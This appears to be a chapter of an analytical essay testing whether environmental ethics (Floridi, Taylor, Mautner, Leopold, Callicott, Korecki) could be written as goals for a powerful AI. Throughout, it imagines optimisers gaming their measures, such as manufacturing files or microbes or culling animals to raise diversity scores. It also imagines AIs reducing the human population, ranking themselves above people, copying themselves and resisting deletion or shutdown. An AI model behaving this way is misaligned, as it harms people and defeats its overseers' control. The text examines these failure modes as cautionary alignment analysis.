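Law 3 has the opposite problem, because it sets no limit on how much information the infosphere should have. If an AI were told to maximise the total, it could keep making computer files, so the law would be as easy to abuse as the bounty on cobras. The law may even apply to things that do not exist. Himma, in *There's something about Mary*, objects that if information objects deserve respect, so do merely possible ones, such as the son a childless woman might have had. He finds this so implausible that he would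 sooner give up the belief that corpses deserve respect. Floridi does treat every logically possible entity as an information entity, and he lists "absence" as the entropy corresponding to actual existence. An AI that took this literally would treat the absence of any possible thing as a defect to repair, and there would always be more of them.

An AI that followed the strict ranking of laws would put the null law first and hardly ever act. If it followed the balance instead, it could destroy almost anything as long as it built enough afterwards. Floridi's emphasis varies. In 1999 he wrote that moral education consists mainly in learning not to interfere with the world, because people seldom know where their interference will lead. In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* he calls the theory "fundamentally proactive" and compares the moral agent to a gardener, who changes the land for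 the better and needs to know a great deal to do it. These remarks are compatible if the gardener has good judgement about when to leave things alone, but the laws do not supply that judgement.

The application to drain a marsh and build a data centre shows how much guidance is missing. Floridi would probably prefer a site where nothing of value would be lost, since he thinks the best change is enrichment without any loss. Without such a site, the null law would count against the project. But he does not favour natural things over artificial ones, and he values construction more than other ethicists concerned with the environment do. The project might therefore be justified on balance, and it would easily be justified if the AI measured information by counting files.

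### Who chooses the level of abstraction?

Anne, Ben and Carole each describe the vehicle in a way that suits their interests. Floridi denies that this makes the choice arbitrary, because a level of abstraction can be good or bad for a given purpose. For example, a child can treat a shoe as a ship in a game, but that description is no use for crossing an ocean.

This answer is circular for an AI whose purpose is to enrich the infosphere. The AI would have to choose its level of abstraction to suit its purpose, but it could not know what that purpose required until it had a level for identifying information objects. If it were free to choose, it could pick a level that made its record look good. For example, it could pick one at which a drained marsh might differ from a living one only in a single reading of the water level.

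The designers could fix the level themselves, but they would then have to write a finite list of features. An AI has no reason to protect any feature missing from its list, as happened with the plants and soil life in the divided nature reserve. Floridi's most abstract level makes this problem worse, because it covers everything by ignoring most of the differences between things. He expects people to move to a more detailed level when a human being is at stake. An AI would need a rule for when to do so, which the theory does not provide.

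*Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (Brey, 2008) raises a related difficulty. People can learn a tree's age from the rings in its trunk, but only because they have the concepts of a tree, a ring and a year. A Martian with other concepts might find different information there, or none. Brey concludes that information depends on the observer, which makes it a poor basis for value that things are supposed to have in themselves. Floridi answers that describing water chemically does not make it a matter of opinion that water is H₂O. The comparison is only partly fair, because an AI with unfamiliar concepts could find out by experiment what water is made of, but not whether a boulder is one information object or a billion.

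### Toxic waste, corpses and rocks

Brey's best-known objection to information ethics is that it makes a human being "as valuable as a vat of toxic waste". The theory assigns value to things as information objects, and a person and a vat are both information objects. Brey argues that if a person is worth more, the extra value has to come from some other theory.

Floridi replies that giving everything some value doesn't mean giving everything the same value, just as all physical things take up space but differ in size. He adds that destroying things may sometimes be a duty. His reply answers the charge that he must protect the vat as strongly as the person, but it gives an AI no way to work out how much more the person is worth.

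Floridi's 1999 paper sketches a scale of dignity. Responsible agents, among whom Floridi lists "human beings, full-AI robots, angels, gods, God", rank highest because only they can understand the infosphere and deliberately improve it. A person therefore outranks a vat of waste. But a very capable AI might understand and improve the infosphere much better than people can. If dignity increases with that ability, such an AI would place itself above every human when it applied the scale. Floridi does not draw this conclusion, but he also does not rank responsible agents against one another, so designers would have to rule it out explicitly.

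Himma's main objection depends on taking an information object to be a set of statements that describe something. That would make it an abstract object like the number 2, which nobody can damage. Dumping Mary's body in a river would not damage the set of true statements about her, so on this reading the four laws are impossible to break. Floridi mentions Himma only in a footnote, as an example of the confusions about the theory. His reply to another critic, Bernd Carsten Stahl, is more helpful. He says it is a mistake to think of an informational entity as a description of something. It is closer to the structure of the thing itself, which a fire can destroy.

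A powerful AI's treatment of a marsh could depend on whether a digital copy preserves the information object. Suppose the AI scanned every plant, animal and grain of soil in the marsh, stored a perfect digital model and then drained the land. If the model preserves the information object, the AI has lost nothing and has freed some space. If the object is the structure of the actual marsh, the AI has destroyed it and made something else. Floridi's reply to Stahl supports the second view, but his pawn example suggests the first, because a cork can replace the wooden piece without any loss to the game. An AI would need to know which properties of a marsh must be preserved, like the pawn's moves, and which can be replaced, like its wood.

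Himma also argues that the theory cannot explain why Mary's corpse deserves more respect than a rock, since both are equally information objects. Floridi can appeal to other things that matter, such as life, sentience or reason. But Himma points out that anyone can appeal to those without accepting information ethics, so it is hard to see how the theory helps rank one object above another.

### What is a minimal value worth?

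Floridi usually defends his theory against absurd results by arguing that an information object's value is minimal and can be overridden. An AI that weighs options would need a measure of how small that value is.

Suppose the designers give each person a value of 1 and each mere information object a value of one billionth. A billion such objects would then be worth as much as one person, and the hard disk of five-byte files would be worth about 1,100 people. Choosing a smaller value would only raise the number of files the AI must create before they outweigh everyone, and a powerful AI could create a great many.

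The designers could instead let mere information objects count only when everything else is equal. Some of what Floridi writes fits this reading, including his comparison of two Earths that differ only in one database. He says his approach can still offer some guidance when every other kind of moral analysis is irrelevant. But an AI that calculates precisely will seldom find two options exactly equal in every other respect, so the value of information objects would almost never affect what it does.

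A cap might work better. The designers could decide that all mere information objects together can never be worth more than a fixed amount, so that the AI would avoid pointless destruction without sacrificing people to preserve files. It would then have some reason to save a unique database but little reason to make a trillion new ones. This seems sensible, but nothing in Floridi's theory determines where the cap should be. The designers would have to choose it by asking how much they care about databases compared with people, so the cap would again depend on human judgement.

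### A foundation for ethics, not a goal for a machine

None of this refutes information ethics as Floridi presents it. He offers "a general frame for moral evaluation", not detailed instructions, and says the theory is not immediately useful for solving specific problems. He also thinks people should often resist the demand for exact definitions. None of the applications he lists, which include privacy, unequal access to digital technology and cheating in computer games, involves giving an AI a goal.

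When Floridi discusses artificial agents, he is mostly concerned with the people who make them. He recalls that in September 2008, Google News presented a 2002 story about United Airlines' risk of bankruptcy as new. Automated trading programs reacted, and the share price fell from $12 to $3 before recovering most of the loss. He argues that such systems can do evil and be accountable for it, but that moral responsibility stays with their designers. He adds that perhaps engineers should never build certain kinds of machine. He does not suggest giving a machine the four laws to carry out.

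A human-centred AI could offer much of what makes information ethics attractive. Brey suggests that many lifeless things deserve respect because of what they mean or could be worth to people, not because they have intrinsic value. An AI that followed Brey would protect libraries, works of art and unique databases, but it would have no reason to fill a disk with random files. Floridi objects that this would set ethics back by decades, to a conservative view centred on humans. If no person or other sentient being would ever use, miss or wonder about a unique database, Floridi would still want the AI to keep it unless something more important were at stake, while Brey could let the AI delete it.

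## Could an AI be told to respect every living thing?

Floridi asked biocentrists why life should matter for its own sake if existence does not. They usually answer that things can go well or badly for an oak, but not for a rock. Biocentrism therefore covers far fewer things than information ethics, and they are easier to identify. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but we can tell a beetle from a rock without choosing a level of abstraction. Deciding what an AI should do about all these organisms is harder, because almost anything it did would kill some of them.

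### From reverence to respect

The theologian and doctor Albert Schweitzer called his ethics "reverence for life". In his autobiography he defined being good as "to preserve life, to promote life" and to help life develop as far as it can. He also described rescuing a young osprey from people who had caught it, then having to either let it starve or kill small fish every day to feed it. He fed it, and felt responsible for every fish. Schweitzer left such choices to the individual conscience and offered no rule for making them, so an AI's designers would find very little in his ethics to write down as instructions.

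Kenneth Goodpaster's *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978) defended biocentrism more systematically. Goodpaster argued that pleasure and pain evolved because they help animals to stay alive, so it would be strange if they mattered morally and life did not. He concluded that every living thing counts morally, but left open how much each one counts. He also accepted that people may be unable to give every organism the consideration it deserves, partly because they have to eat. These limits would apply less to an AI, which doesn't eat and could keep track of many more organisms than a person can.

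The fullest version of biocentrism is Paul Taylor's 1986 book *Respect for Nature*. *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (Taylor, 1981) had already described its three parts: an attitude of respect, a set of beliefs that supports the attitude, and a system of moral rules. The central belief is that organisms are teleological centers of life. *Paul Taylor “Biocentric Egalitarianism” or "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of a bulldozer crushing a tree's roots, which harms the tree without causing it pain.

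Taylor also denies that humans are superior to other organisms. People can do mathematics, but some sponges can regenerate after being put through a blender. Anyone who ranks mathematics higher is judging it by its value in a human life, but climbing trees is worth more than mathematics in a monkey's life. Taylor concludes that all organisms have equal inherent worth, his term for the intrinsic value of a living thing.

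Gene Spitler objected that on this view killing a wildflower would be as bad as killing a person. *In Defense of Biocentrism* (Taylor, 1983) rejected the charge. In his later book, Taylor set out rules for how people should live among living things he considered their equals but which they cannot avoid killing.

### Four duties and five principles

Taylor gives people four duties towards wild organisms:

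- **Non-maleficence:** do not harm them.
- **Non-interference:** leave them and their ecosystems alone.
- **Fidelity:** do not deceive or betray wild animals, as a hunter does with a baited trap.
- **Restitutive justice:** make amends for any wrong done to them.

An AI with these duties would not try to stop herons eating frogs, although Floridi's laws might require it to. Non-maleficence forbids causing harm but does not require anyone to prevent it, and non-interference assumes that nothing goes wrong in wild nature. *Priority Principles (and Duties) of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, from the same course, questions whether Taylor is entitled to that assumption. Taylor values individuals, and a frog is certainly harmed when a heron eats it.

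People cannot live without breaking the first two duties, so Taylor adds five priority principles for conflicts between humans and other organisms. These principles depend on a distinction between basic interests, such as life and health, and non-basic ones.

| Principle | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An organism threatens a person's life or basic health | The person may kill it, after trying to avoid the conflict and if nothing less harmful would work |
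| Proportionality | A non-basic human interest treats organisms as mere resources, as when hunters kill elephants for ivory piano keys | Humans must give way |
| Minimum wrong | An important but non-basic human interest is compatible with respect for nature, as when a town clears trees for a library | Humans may go ahead in the way that does the fewest wrongs |
| Distributive justice | Basic human interests conflict with the basic interests of harmless organisms | Both sides get a fair share of land, water and other resources |
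| Restitutive justice | The two principles above still leave organisms harmed | Humans must compensate in proportion to the harm |

The third principle is a large exception to Taylor's general preference for basic interests. He allows people to kill a tree to build a library, even though the tree's interest is basic and theirs is not. One question in the course notes is whether this is compatible with equal worth. It is hard to see how it could be if the life lost were a person's.

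Distributive justice also leads Taylor to an unusual argument for vegetarianism. In his view, plants and animals have equal worth, so eating a carrot is no better in itself than eating a rabbit. But growing crops for people takes much less land than growing them for livestock, and the land saved can go to other species.

### A hospital on a meadow

Suppose a town wants to build a hospital on a meadow, and an AI has to apply Taylor's principles to the plan.

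The AI might justify clearing a meadow for a hospital as self-defence, because the hospital protects people from disease, but the grass isn't making anyone ill. Self-defence would allow doctors to kill the bacteria that infect their patients, though disinfectant also kills many harmless microbes. If the meadow has ticks that sometimes carry Lyme disease, the AI must judge how likely and how direct a threat has to be before it justifies clearing the land.

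The AI must next decide whether the hospital serves a basic interest. An emergency ward does, but a cosmetic surgery clinic and a café do not, and the plan may put all three in one building. If the AI treats the whole project as basic, distributive justice applies. If it treats the project as important but non-basic, it should use minimum wrong. To rule out proportionality, it must also judge whether the builders are treating the meadow as a mere resource, which depends partly on their attitude.

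Under the principle of minimum wrong, the AI would have to compare designs. A tall building would cover less grass, but more birds might fly into its windows. The AI would therefore need to know whether killing a bird and killing a clump of grass count as one wrong each. It could also catch the voles in baited traps and move them elsewhere. This would save their lives but deceive them, so the AI would have to weigh fidelity against non-maleficence.

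A fair share is no easier to define. The course notes give "equal?" as a possible meaning. The town may already occupy most of its valley while the surrounding county is nearly empty, so whether it has exceeded its fair share could depend on where the AI draws the boundary.

Finally, the town owes compensation, perhaps by protecting another meadow permanently. Taylor would require this even though it wouldn't help an orchid that dies under the hospital, just as mitigation credits didn't help the plants in the marsh. One question in the course notes is whether the town owes this to the individual plants or to their species. The AI would have to decide that, and also how much compensation is enough.

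A conscientious planner could use these principles to reach a reasonable decision and explain it. Taylor expected readers to need judgement, and when the principles don't settle a case, he refers them to an ideal of human civilisation in harmony with nature. But as a specification for a machine, the principles mostly raise good questions without determining the answers. A powerful AI with another use for the meadow could probably find answers that let it build there.

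A human-centred AI might decide the case in much the same way. James Sterba, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, argues that the most defensible human-centred and non-human-centred theories lead to the same principles of environmental justice. If he is right, the choice between these theories matters less for ordinary planning decisions than for unfamiliar actions that only a powerful AI could carry out.

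### Ranking organisms

Many philosophers reject the idea that all living things have equal worth. Owe and colleagues report David Schmidtz's objection that it ignores important differences between simple and advanced forms of life. They also cite Callicott's complaint that it would place intolerable restraints on people, who must exploit other organisms to live.

Other biocentrists therefore rank organisms. Robin Attfield holds that all living things count but that some count much more than others. Gary Varner argues that the death of a creature with desires is generally worse than the death of one without. Either view makes the hospital easier to justify and gives people little reason to feel guilty about using disinfectant.

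Taylor would reply that a ranking made by humans predictably puts humans at the top. An AI's designers must also either give each kind of organism a numerical weight, in which case enough microbes can outweigh a person, or decide that no number of microbes ever could. The second choice protects people but leaves microbes with almost no influence, much like information objects that count only when everything else is equal.

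### Adding up life

An engineer who wanted a single number could score how well each organism is doing and add up the scores, giving every organism the same weight. Taylor did not propose this, since his theory concerns duties rather than maximizing a total, but it is an obvious way to represent equal worth numerically.

Bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled microbes, would make up almost all of the total. Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe (1998) estimated in *Prokaryotes* that there are 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ of these cells on Earth. Later estimates are nearer 10³⁰, mainly because researchers found fewer cells than expected beneath the sea floor. There are about 8 billion people, so even the lower figure means more than 100 billion billion microbes per person.

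The correction makes no practical difference. A gram of fertile soil can contain a billion bacteria, so a spoonful or two can hold more bacteria than there are people on Earth. An AI maximising this total would focus on what bacteria need and value people mainly as a source of warmth and nutrients for them.

Weighting organisms by mass gives large ones more influence. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes, bacteria about 70 billion, and humans 0.06 billion, or 0.01% of the total. The human figure is consistent with 8 billion people who weigh an average of 50 kilograms, including children, and are 15% carbon.

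An AI using this weighting would give trees most of the weight. A mature forest can hold 150 tonnes of carbon per hectare, so 50 hectares of such forest would count as much as a city of a million people.

Designers could instead weight humans heavily enough to dominate the total. With 5 × 10³⁰ microbes, each person would have to be worth more than 600 billion billion of them just for humanity to equal their combined value. The AI could then breed more microbes, and some bacteria can double their numbers in 20 minutes with enough food.

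### Kilograms of life multiplied by years

*Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (Mautner, 2009) defends a form of biocentrism called "panbiotic ethics", which seeks to maximise life in all the places it could reach. Michael Mautner, a chemist at Virginia Commonwealth University, has grown algae and asparagus on material from meteorites to find out whether asteroids could support life. Panbiotic ethics goes far beyond Taylor's wish to leave organisms alone. Whether anyone should settle or seed other worlds is a separate dispute.

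Mautner's measure is called BIOTA, for "Biomass Integrated Over Times Available". If B(t) is the mass of living matter at time t, then

BIOTA = ∫ B(t) dt,

taken over the period in which life exists, and its unit is the kilogram-year. A person who weighs 70 kilograms for 80 years contributes 5,600 kilogram-years. A pond with 5,600 kilograms of algae contributes as much in one year.

Mautner (2014), in *Astroecology, cosmo-ecology, and the future of life*, puts the mass of life on Earth at about 10¹⁵ kilograms. If that mass has been constant for the last billion years, life on Earth has amounted to 10²⁴ kilogram-years over that time. Carbon-rich asteroids contain enough usable phosphorus to make 10¹⁸ kilograms of living matter, which could add 10²⁷ kilogram-years over the next billion years, a thousand times as much. In a footnote to the 2009 paper, Mautner writes that the ultimate maximum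 would require "converting all matter to biomass" and making it last as long as possible, so the Earth, its cities and the meadow would all be converted.

BIOTA would be as easy to abuse as the cobra bounty, because living matter is easy to make in bulk. A strong optimiser would look for the type of organism that produces the most kilogram-years per unit of resources.

Humans would be a poor choice for an AI trying to sustain as much living mass as possible. Mautner budgets 100 watts per kilogram for humans and calculates that life on Earth as a whole uses about 30. When energy is scarce, the same power could therefore support more than three times as much general biomass as human biomass. When materials are scarce, his earlier figures suggest that the asteroids could supply enough for about twice as much general biomass as human biomass.

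The total also depends on how much living matter is wasted. If a fraction k of it is lost for good each year, each kilogram yields 1/k kilogram-years in total, so a loss of 1% a year gives 100 and a loss of 0.1% gives 1,000. The best organisms for BIOTA would therefore be slow, undemanding ones that an AI could seal in and leave undisturbed. Some bacteria under the sea floor, for example, live on so little energy that they may take centuries to divide. People would be less suitable because they lose matter when they open airlocks and launch rockets.

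Microbes are also the easiest organisms to send to other stars. Mautner's plan for seeding other solar systems uses capsules that each carry 100,000 microbes with a combined mass of a ten-billionth of a kilogram. A machine with the goal of growing biomass near another star could send these capsules long before it could send large animals.

An AI might choose trees over microbes, since trees already make up most of the living mass on Earth. But much of a tree is inert wood, and Mautner's 2014 paper describes the quantity as active biomass, so the choice could depend on whether wood counts as active.

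Mautner hopes for diverse species and civilisations, says that the quality of life matters, and suggests that people may wish to maximise conscious life. He acknowledges that the BIOTA formula leaves quality out, so a strong optimiser would probably sacrifice it. He also insists that control must stay with biological brains, because they have a stake in the survival of organic life. An AI that followed all of his advice would therefore refuse to take charge of the project, but the formula itself does not require this.

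Mautner also treats a danger to all life as an infinite risk that no finite benefit can justify. This principle would be hard for any machine to apply, because almost every option has some tiny chance of contributing to such a disaster. An AI that took it literally would either reject everything or spend all its effort on reducing those chances, however much that harmed the organisms alive now.

### Do machines have a good of their own?

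Mautner defines life as a process of self-propagation through DNA and proteins, so software cannot count towards his total amount of life. Taylor values organisms because they are organised around goals, which makes machines harder to exclude. A car needs oil much as a plant needs water, and a heat-seeking missile pursues a target much as a plant grows towards the light.

Biocentrists usually reply that the car's need for oil is really its owner's need. Nobody is harmed when an unwanted car rusts, but drought is bad for a tree even if no person ever sees the tree.

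The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler argue that this reply fails. Since a plant has no mind, they say, any goals it has come from natural selection. Flowers make nectar because nectar attracted pollinators to their ancestors, so attracting pollinators is what the nectar is for. But people also select the parts of machines for what they do. A wheelbarrow has two handles because that lets someone push it. If selection is enough to give a flower goals, and having goals is enough to give it a good of its own, then a wheelbarrow has a good of its own too.

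Basl and Sandler then look for a difference that would justify respecting the flower but not the wheelbarrow. Saying that only the flower is alive repeats the claim that needs defending. Organisms repair themselves and respond to changes, but a computer also speeds up its fan when it gets hot and isolates infected files. People make machines for their own use, but they also bred some dogs to catch rats, and breaking such a dog's leg is still bad for the dog. It also isn't enough that a machine's goals came from its designer, because a child's ambition to be a musician would still be the child's even if parents had shaped it.

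The examples of the dog and the child may be so persuasive because both have minds. Basl and Sandler also mention blueberry bushes, which people bred for better fruit but which still do badly in alkaline soil. A biocentrist can hardly deny that such soil is bad for the bushes.

They conclude that artefacts do have a good of their own, but that having one only makes something a candidate for moral concern. In a separate paper, Basl argues that people need not worry about such interests in current machines. In his 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, he uses the problem of artefacts against biocentrism. If mindless organisms deserve moral concern because of their goals, so do mindless artefacts, and Basl thinks it more reasonable to exclude both.

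By Basl and Sandler's account, a trained AI model has a good of its own even if it feels nothing, because training selects its internal settings for what they do. It repeatedly adjusts the settings and keeps the adjustments that improve the model's performance. An AI that added up the good of everything with goals could then increase the total by copying itself. It would increase the total more by copying a thermostat program, because that takes up much less memory.

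Designers could adopt a definition like Mautner's and count only organisms made of DNA and proteins. That would stop the copying, but it would also exclude any living thing with a different chemistry. Owe and colleagues note that researchers have already made digital "lifeforms" that behave in ways comparable to natural life, and the definition would exclude these too. Taylor's theory gives no clear reason why it should matter what a living thing is made of.

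### Duties without a total

Taylor's followers have a good answer to much of this, because his duties forbid harming organisms but do not require anyone to create more of them. A bacterium that never exists has no good to damage. An AI that followed Taylor would therefore have no reason to grow bacteria or send them to other stars. Even if these duties covered machines, it would have no reason to copy itself. It might regard deleting a copy as a harm, however, and its designers would need to prevent it from resisting deletion for that reason.

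Following the duties strictly could make an AI almost useless. It could not dig a garden or wash a floor without killing microbes, and self-defence would justify killing only the dangerous ones. To do nearly anything, it would need the priority principles, which bring back the counting that the duties avoid.

If every dead organism counts as one wrong, an AI following the principle of minimum wrong would put the hospital wherever the soil has the fewest bacteria. Orchids often grow in poor soil, so it might choose the last place in the county where they survive. Counting organisms would also distort compensation. The top 10 centimetres of a one-hectare meadow could contain about 10¹⁸ bacteria. The AI could replace them with a large industrial tank of cultured bacteria, and the loss of the orchids, beetles and voles would add almost nothing to the compensation required.

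## Could an AI be told to put ecosystems first?

To an ecocentrist, a tank of bacteria is a poor replacement for a meadow because it reproduces none of the ways the meadow's orchids, beetles and voles depend on one another and on the soil. An ecocentrist AI would value the meadow as a whole, and because old ecosystems are hard to copy, it would have less to gain from filling the world with substitutes that are easy to make. But ecologists often disagree about where one ecosystem ends and the next begins, and about what it means for an ecosystem to do well.

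### From conqueror to citizen

As a young forester in the American Southwest, Aldo Leopold shot wolves because he thought fewer wolves would mean more deer for hunters. He later saw mountains where the deer had multiplied, eaten nearly every plant they could reach and starved. Leopold (1949) concluded that people should stop acting as conquerors of the land and each become a "plain member and citizen" of it, because a conqueror wrongly assumes he knows what makes the land community work and which of its members are worthless.

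Leopold also distrusted conservation that protects only what is useful. In *The Land Ethic*, he doubts that people could sell, eat or otherwise profit from more than 5% of Wisconsin's 22,000 native higher plants and animals, but he holds that the rest are also entitled to continue. His maxim makes the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the natural community the test of right and wrong, so it covers them too.

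Holmes Rolston extended this concern to species. He called extinction "superkilling" because it ends a form of life that might have lasted millions more years, rather than a single plant's life of a few years. He accepted that an ecosystem has no mind or centre as an organism does, but thought its value lay in its ability to produce organisms and species.

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess coined the term "deep ecology" in 1973, contrasting it with a shallow ecology movement that fights pollution mainly for the sake of people in rich countries. In 1984 he and George Sessions published eight principles, including that people may reduce the richness and diversity of life only to satisfy vital needs, and that non-human life cannot flourish without a smaller human population. Naess, an admirer of Gandhi, believed in non-violence. An AI that adopted the eight principles without that belief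 would have a reason to reduce the human population and no objection to doing so by force.

Ecocentrists also differ over how much people should do for ecosystems. Hassan (2021), in *Inherit the Wasteland*, notes that some versions of ecocentrism give people a reason to preserve ecosystems, while stronger versions give people a reason to promote them. An AI that only preserved ecosystems would leave a wheat field alone, but one that promoted them might turn the field, and then the town beside it, back into prairie.

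### The charge of environmental fascism

If value lies in the whole ecosystem, an individual matters only for what it contributes. *Leopold's Land Ethic*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a longleaf pine forest, where an endangered red-cockaded woodpecker contributes far more than a deer. Humans do badly by this standard because they are so numerous and do so much damage.

Callicott accepted this implication in a 1980 essay. He wrote that the more deer there are, the less precious each one is, and that environmentalists should apply the same logic to people. He suggested that humans, as omnivores, should perhaps be about twice as numerous as bears, allowing for differences in size. The world has roughly a million bears, so this would mean a human population of a few million.

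In 1983 Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended the rights of individual animals, called this kind of view "environmental fascism" because it sacrifices the individual to the whole. Callicott had not proposed killing anyone, and he later explained that he had drawn the contrast between environmental ethics and animal liberation as sharply as he could because people kept confusing the two. But an AI might take the 1980 essay as a plan, and a powerful AI might be able to carry it out.

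Callicott revised his view and now holds that communities and their individual members both have intrinsic value, according to Peped's student reading *Extract 1*. The land ethic adds to people's older duties and does not "cancel human morality", as a Social Science Library summary puts it.

Callicott also proposed two rules for conflicts between duties, in a chapter on ecofascism in *Beyond the Land Ethic*. Duties to older and closer communities, such as the family, come before duties to newer and more distant ones. But stronger interests come before weaker ones, and this second rule can override the first. Loggers in the American Northwest belong to a closer community than the spotted owl does. Callicott would still protect the old forest, because the survival of a species is a stronger interest than keeping a particular job.

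Callicott's rules give priority to closer communities and to stronger interests. They would stop a person from killing neighbours to save a marsh, since the neighbours are closer and their interest in staying alive is as strong as any. The rules would be less reliable in an AI, which has no family and is not human. If it ranked communities by their closeness to itself, other AIs might come first. Designers could tell it to rank them as a human would, but then ordinary human morality would be protecting people from the ecocentric goal. The AI would also need a way to compare the strength of a forest's interests with a town's, and Callicott does not provide one.

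### Korecki's minimal rule

*Biospheric AI* (2024), by TU Delft researcher Marcin Korecki, is one of the few explicit proposals to build an AI around the living world. Korecki defines the biosphere as all life on Earth, understood as interdependent. His central thesis is that harming the biosphere harms humans. He compares people to the organs of a body, which suffer when the body does.

In his argument from consequences, Korecki combines this thesis with the assumption that AI should not harm humans, and concludes that AI should not harm the biosphere. He acknowledges that the argument is human-centred, and points out that it can therefore persuade people who care only about humans. But it gives an AI no reason to prevent ecological damage that hurts no humans.

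The comparison with organs does not rule out such damage. Surgeons can remove an appendix without harming the patient, and people can live well with one kidney. If the Devil's Hole pupfish died out tomorrow, probably nobody's food, water or health would suffer. Some losses even help people, such as the near-eradication of the Guinea worm, a parasite that grows up to a metre long inside the body. The comparison does show that people could not survive the collapse of the whole biosphere. Many smaller losses, such as large-scale deforestation, also hurt them.

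Korecki's other argument is based on duty. If the biosphere has moral rights, harming it is wrong whether or not people suffer. He does not show that it has such rights, so he adds a fallback based on Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. If everyone harmed the biosphere, human life would become impossible, and so would morality. The principle may rule out draining marshes whenever it is profitable, but it is less clear that it rules out draining one marsh in a county that has many.

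Both arguments lead to what Korecki calls a minimal ethics: AI should not harm the biosphere. He chose a prohibition because he thinks harm is easier to recognise than flourishing. Like Taylor's duties, it gives an AI no reason to fill space with anything. How it would work depends on what counts as harm, and Korecki describes harm in several ways:

- In the most general sense, it is harm to any part of the biosphere. This would forbid almost everything, including farming.
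- It is cutting natural cycles or destroying living systems on a large scale, beyond their ability to regenerate. This is the most usable version, although an AI could cut down an ancient forest and argue that it would grow back in 400 years.
- It is a significant reduction in the biosphere's "future possibilities of becoming". Nobody knows how to measure that.
- It is a reduction in the number of living beings that natural systems can support. Microbes would dominate this count, as they dominate any count of organisms. Sewage can increase the number of bacteria a lake supports, so an AI might see pollution as an improvement.

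Korecki recognises the worry that an AI might kill people because they destroy the biosphere. He answers that people are part of the biosphere, so a rule against harming it protects them too. But he also says that death need not harm the biosphere, because predators and parasites kill all the time. So an AI could treat killing people as a cull. To prevent this, the designers would have to specify that human deaths matter in a way that deer deaths do not.

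He also imagines an AI whose body depends on living systems and decomposes at the end of its working life. He argues that such an AI would have no incentive to destroy the biosphere. But humans already depend on the biosphere completely and still clear forests. An AI powered by a particular kind of algae would have a reason to look after the algae, but not the pupfish, and it would lose even that reason if it found a cheaper source of power. The dependence would also matter to the AI only if it wanted to keep running, and such an AI may resist being switched off.

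Korecki calls it "misguided" to have an AI optimise the biosphere, given how little anyone understands about it. Helping one species can harm another and upset a balance, as Leopold found with the deer. He would rather use AI to study living things while disturbing them as little as possible. Researchers could use it to decode the calls of sperm whales, for example, or to learn how trees and fungi exchange chemicals underground. He also suggests that language models could speak for ecosystems in legal disputes.

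### Planet-centred AI

Pérez-Ortiz (2026) is just as cautious in *Position*, a position paper from June. She argues that AI should become "planet-centered", which means taking ecosystems and long-term effects into account from the start of a project. As an example of how effects can spread, she notes that warmer seas help jellyfish multiply, and the jellyfish clog the cooling pipes of coastal power stations, forcing them to shut down.

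The paper's main example of a conservation project going wrong is an AI that plans anti-poaching patrols. Its developers score it on how many poachers it detects. Poachers may respond by moving elsewhere or becoming more violent, while surveillance alienates the villagers whose help the reserve needs. Visible arrests attract donations that might have gone to community projects, and attacks on rangers seem to justify more force. The AI's score could keep rising while the prospects for wildlife got worse.

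Pérez-Ortiz therefore rejects any single score. She wants developers to show how a system affects several goals, so that people can discuss the trade-offs, and she wants developers to be ready to withdraw the system. Her approach makes AI an aid to human decisions, so it avoids most of the dangers of a powerful optimiser with an ecological goal. It also leaves open what such an optimiser should aim for.

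The proposal is less ecocentric than its name suggests. Pérez-Ortiz presents it as an extension of human-centred AI that widens moral concern to ecosystems and non-human life "as conditions for human flourishing". Leopold, by contrast, thought they were entitled to exist even if they were no use to anyone. Pérez-Ortiz's objection to a purely human-centred approach is practical. If developers notice environmental damage only once it hurts people, they may notice too late. A human-centred AI that looked far enough ahead could avoid much of this problem, though it would still have little reason to save the pupfish.

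### What could an AI count?

The simplest measure of an ecosystem is species richness, the number of species in it, whether native or introduced. New Zealand has about 2,000 native plant species, and roughly as many introduced ones now grow wild there. Very few of the native plants have died out, so the number of plant species has almost doubled since people arrived. An AI that maximised richness would treat this as an improvement and import more species.

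Many ecologists use the Shannon index, which also considers how evenly individuals are divided among species. It uses the same formula as Shannon's measure of information, usually with natural logarithms:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of individuals that belong to species i. Ecologists often convert H into an effective number of species, e^H. This is the number of equally common species that would give the same index.

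Suppose a small reserve has three species of animal, with 80, 10 and 10 individuals. The Shannon index H is about 0.64, and the effective number of species is about 1.9. An AI could raise the effective number to 3 by killing 70 animals of the most common species, leaving 10 of each.

| What the AI does | Animals | Species | Effective number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 3 | 1.9 |
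| Kills 70 of the commonest species | 30 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Adds 10 foreign species, with 10 animals each | 200 | 13 | 8.7 |
| Replaces everything with 20 foreign species, with 5 animals each | 100 | 20 | 20.0 |

The AI gets the highest score by destroying the original community, because neither measure depends on which species are present. Some healthy ecosystems also have few species. A single kind of grass covers much of a typical salt marsh, because few plants can survive regular flooding by the sea. An AI maximising diversity would treat the marsh as a failure and might try to keep the sea out.

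Measures of biotic integrity come closer to what Leopold had in mind. In 1981 the biologist James Karr introduced one for streams in the American Midwest. It compares the fish in a stream with those in similar streams that people have hardly disturbed. Biologists give 1, 3 or 5 points for each of 12 features, such as the number of sensitive species and the proportion of diseased fish, so the total runs from 12 to 60.

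This index is a better target than richness or the Shannon index. It has a maximum score of 60, so an AI that reached it would have little left to gain, and it depends on which species are present. An AI could still cheat by removing sick fish and releasing sensitive ones just before a survey. Even a score of 60 obtained without cheating would not measure the condition of the birds or mosses. The index also requires an undisturbed stream for comparison, and many kinds of ecosystem may have no undisturbed examples left.

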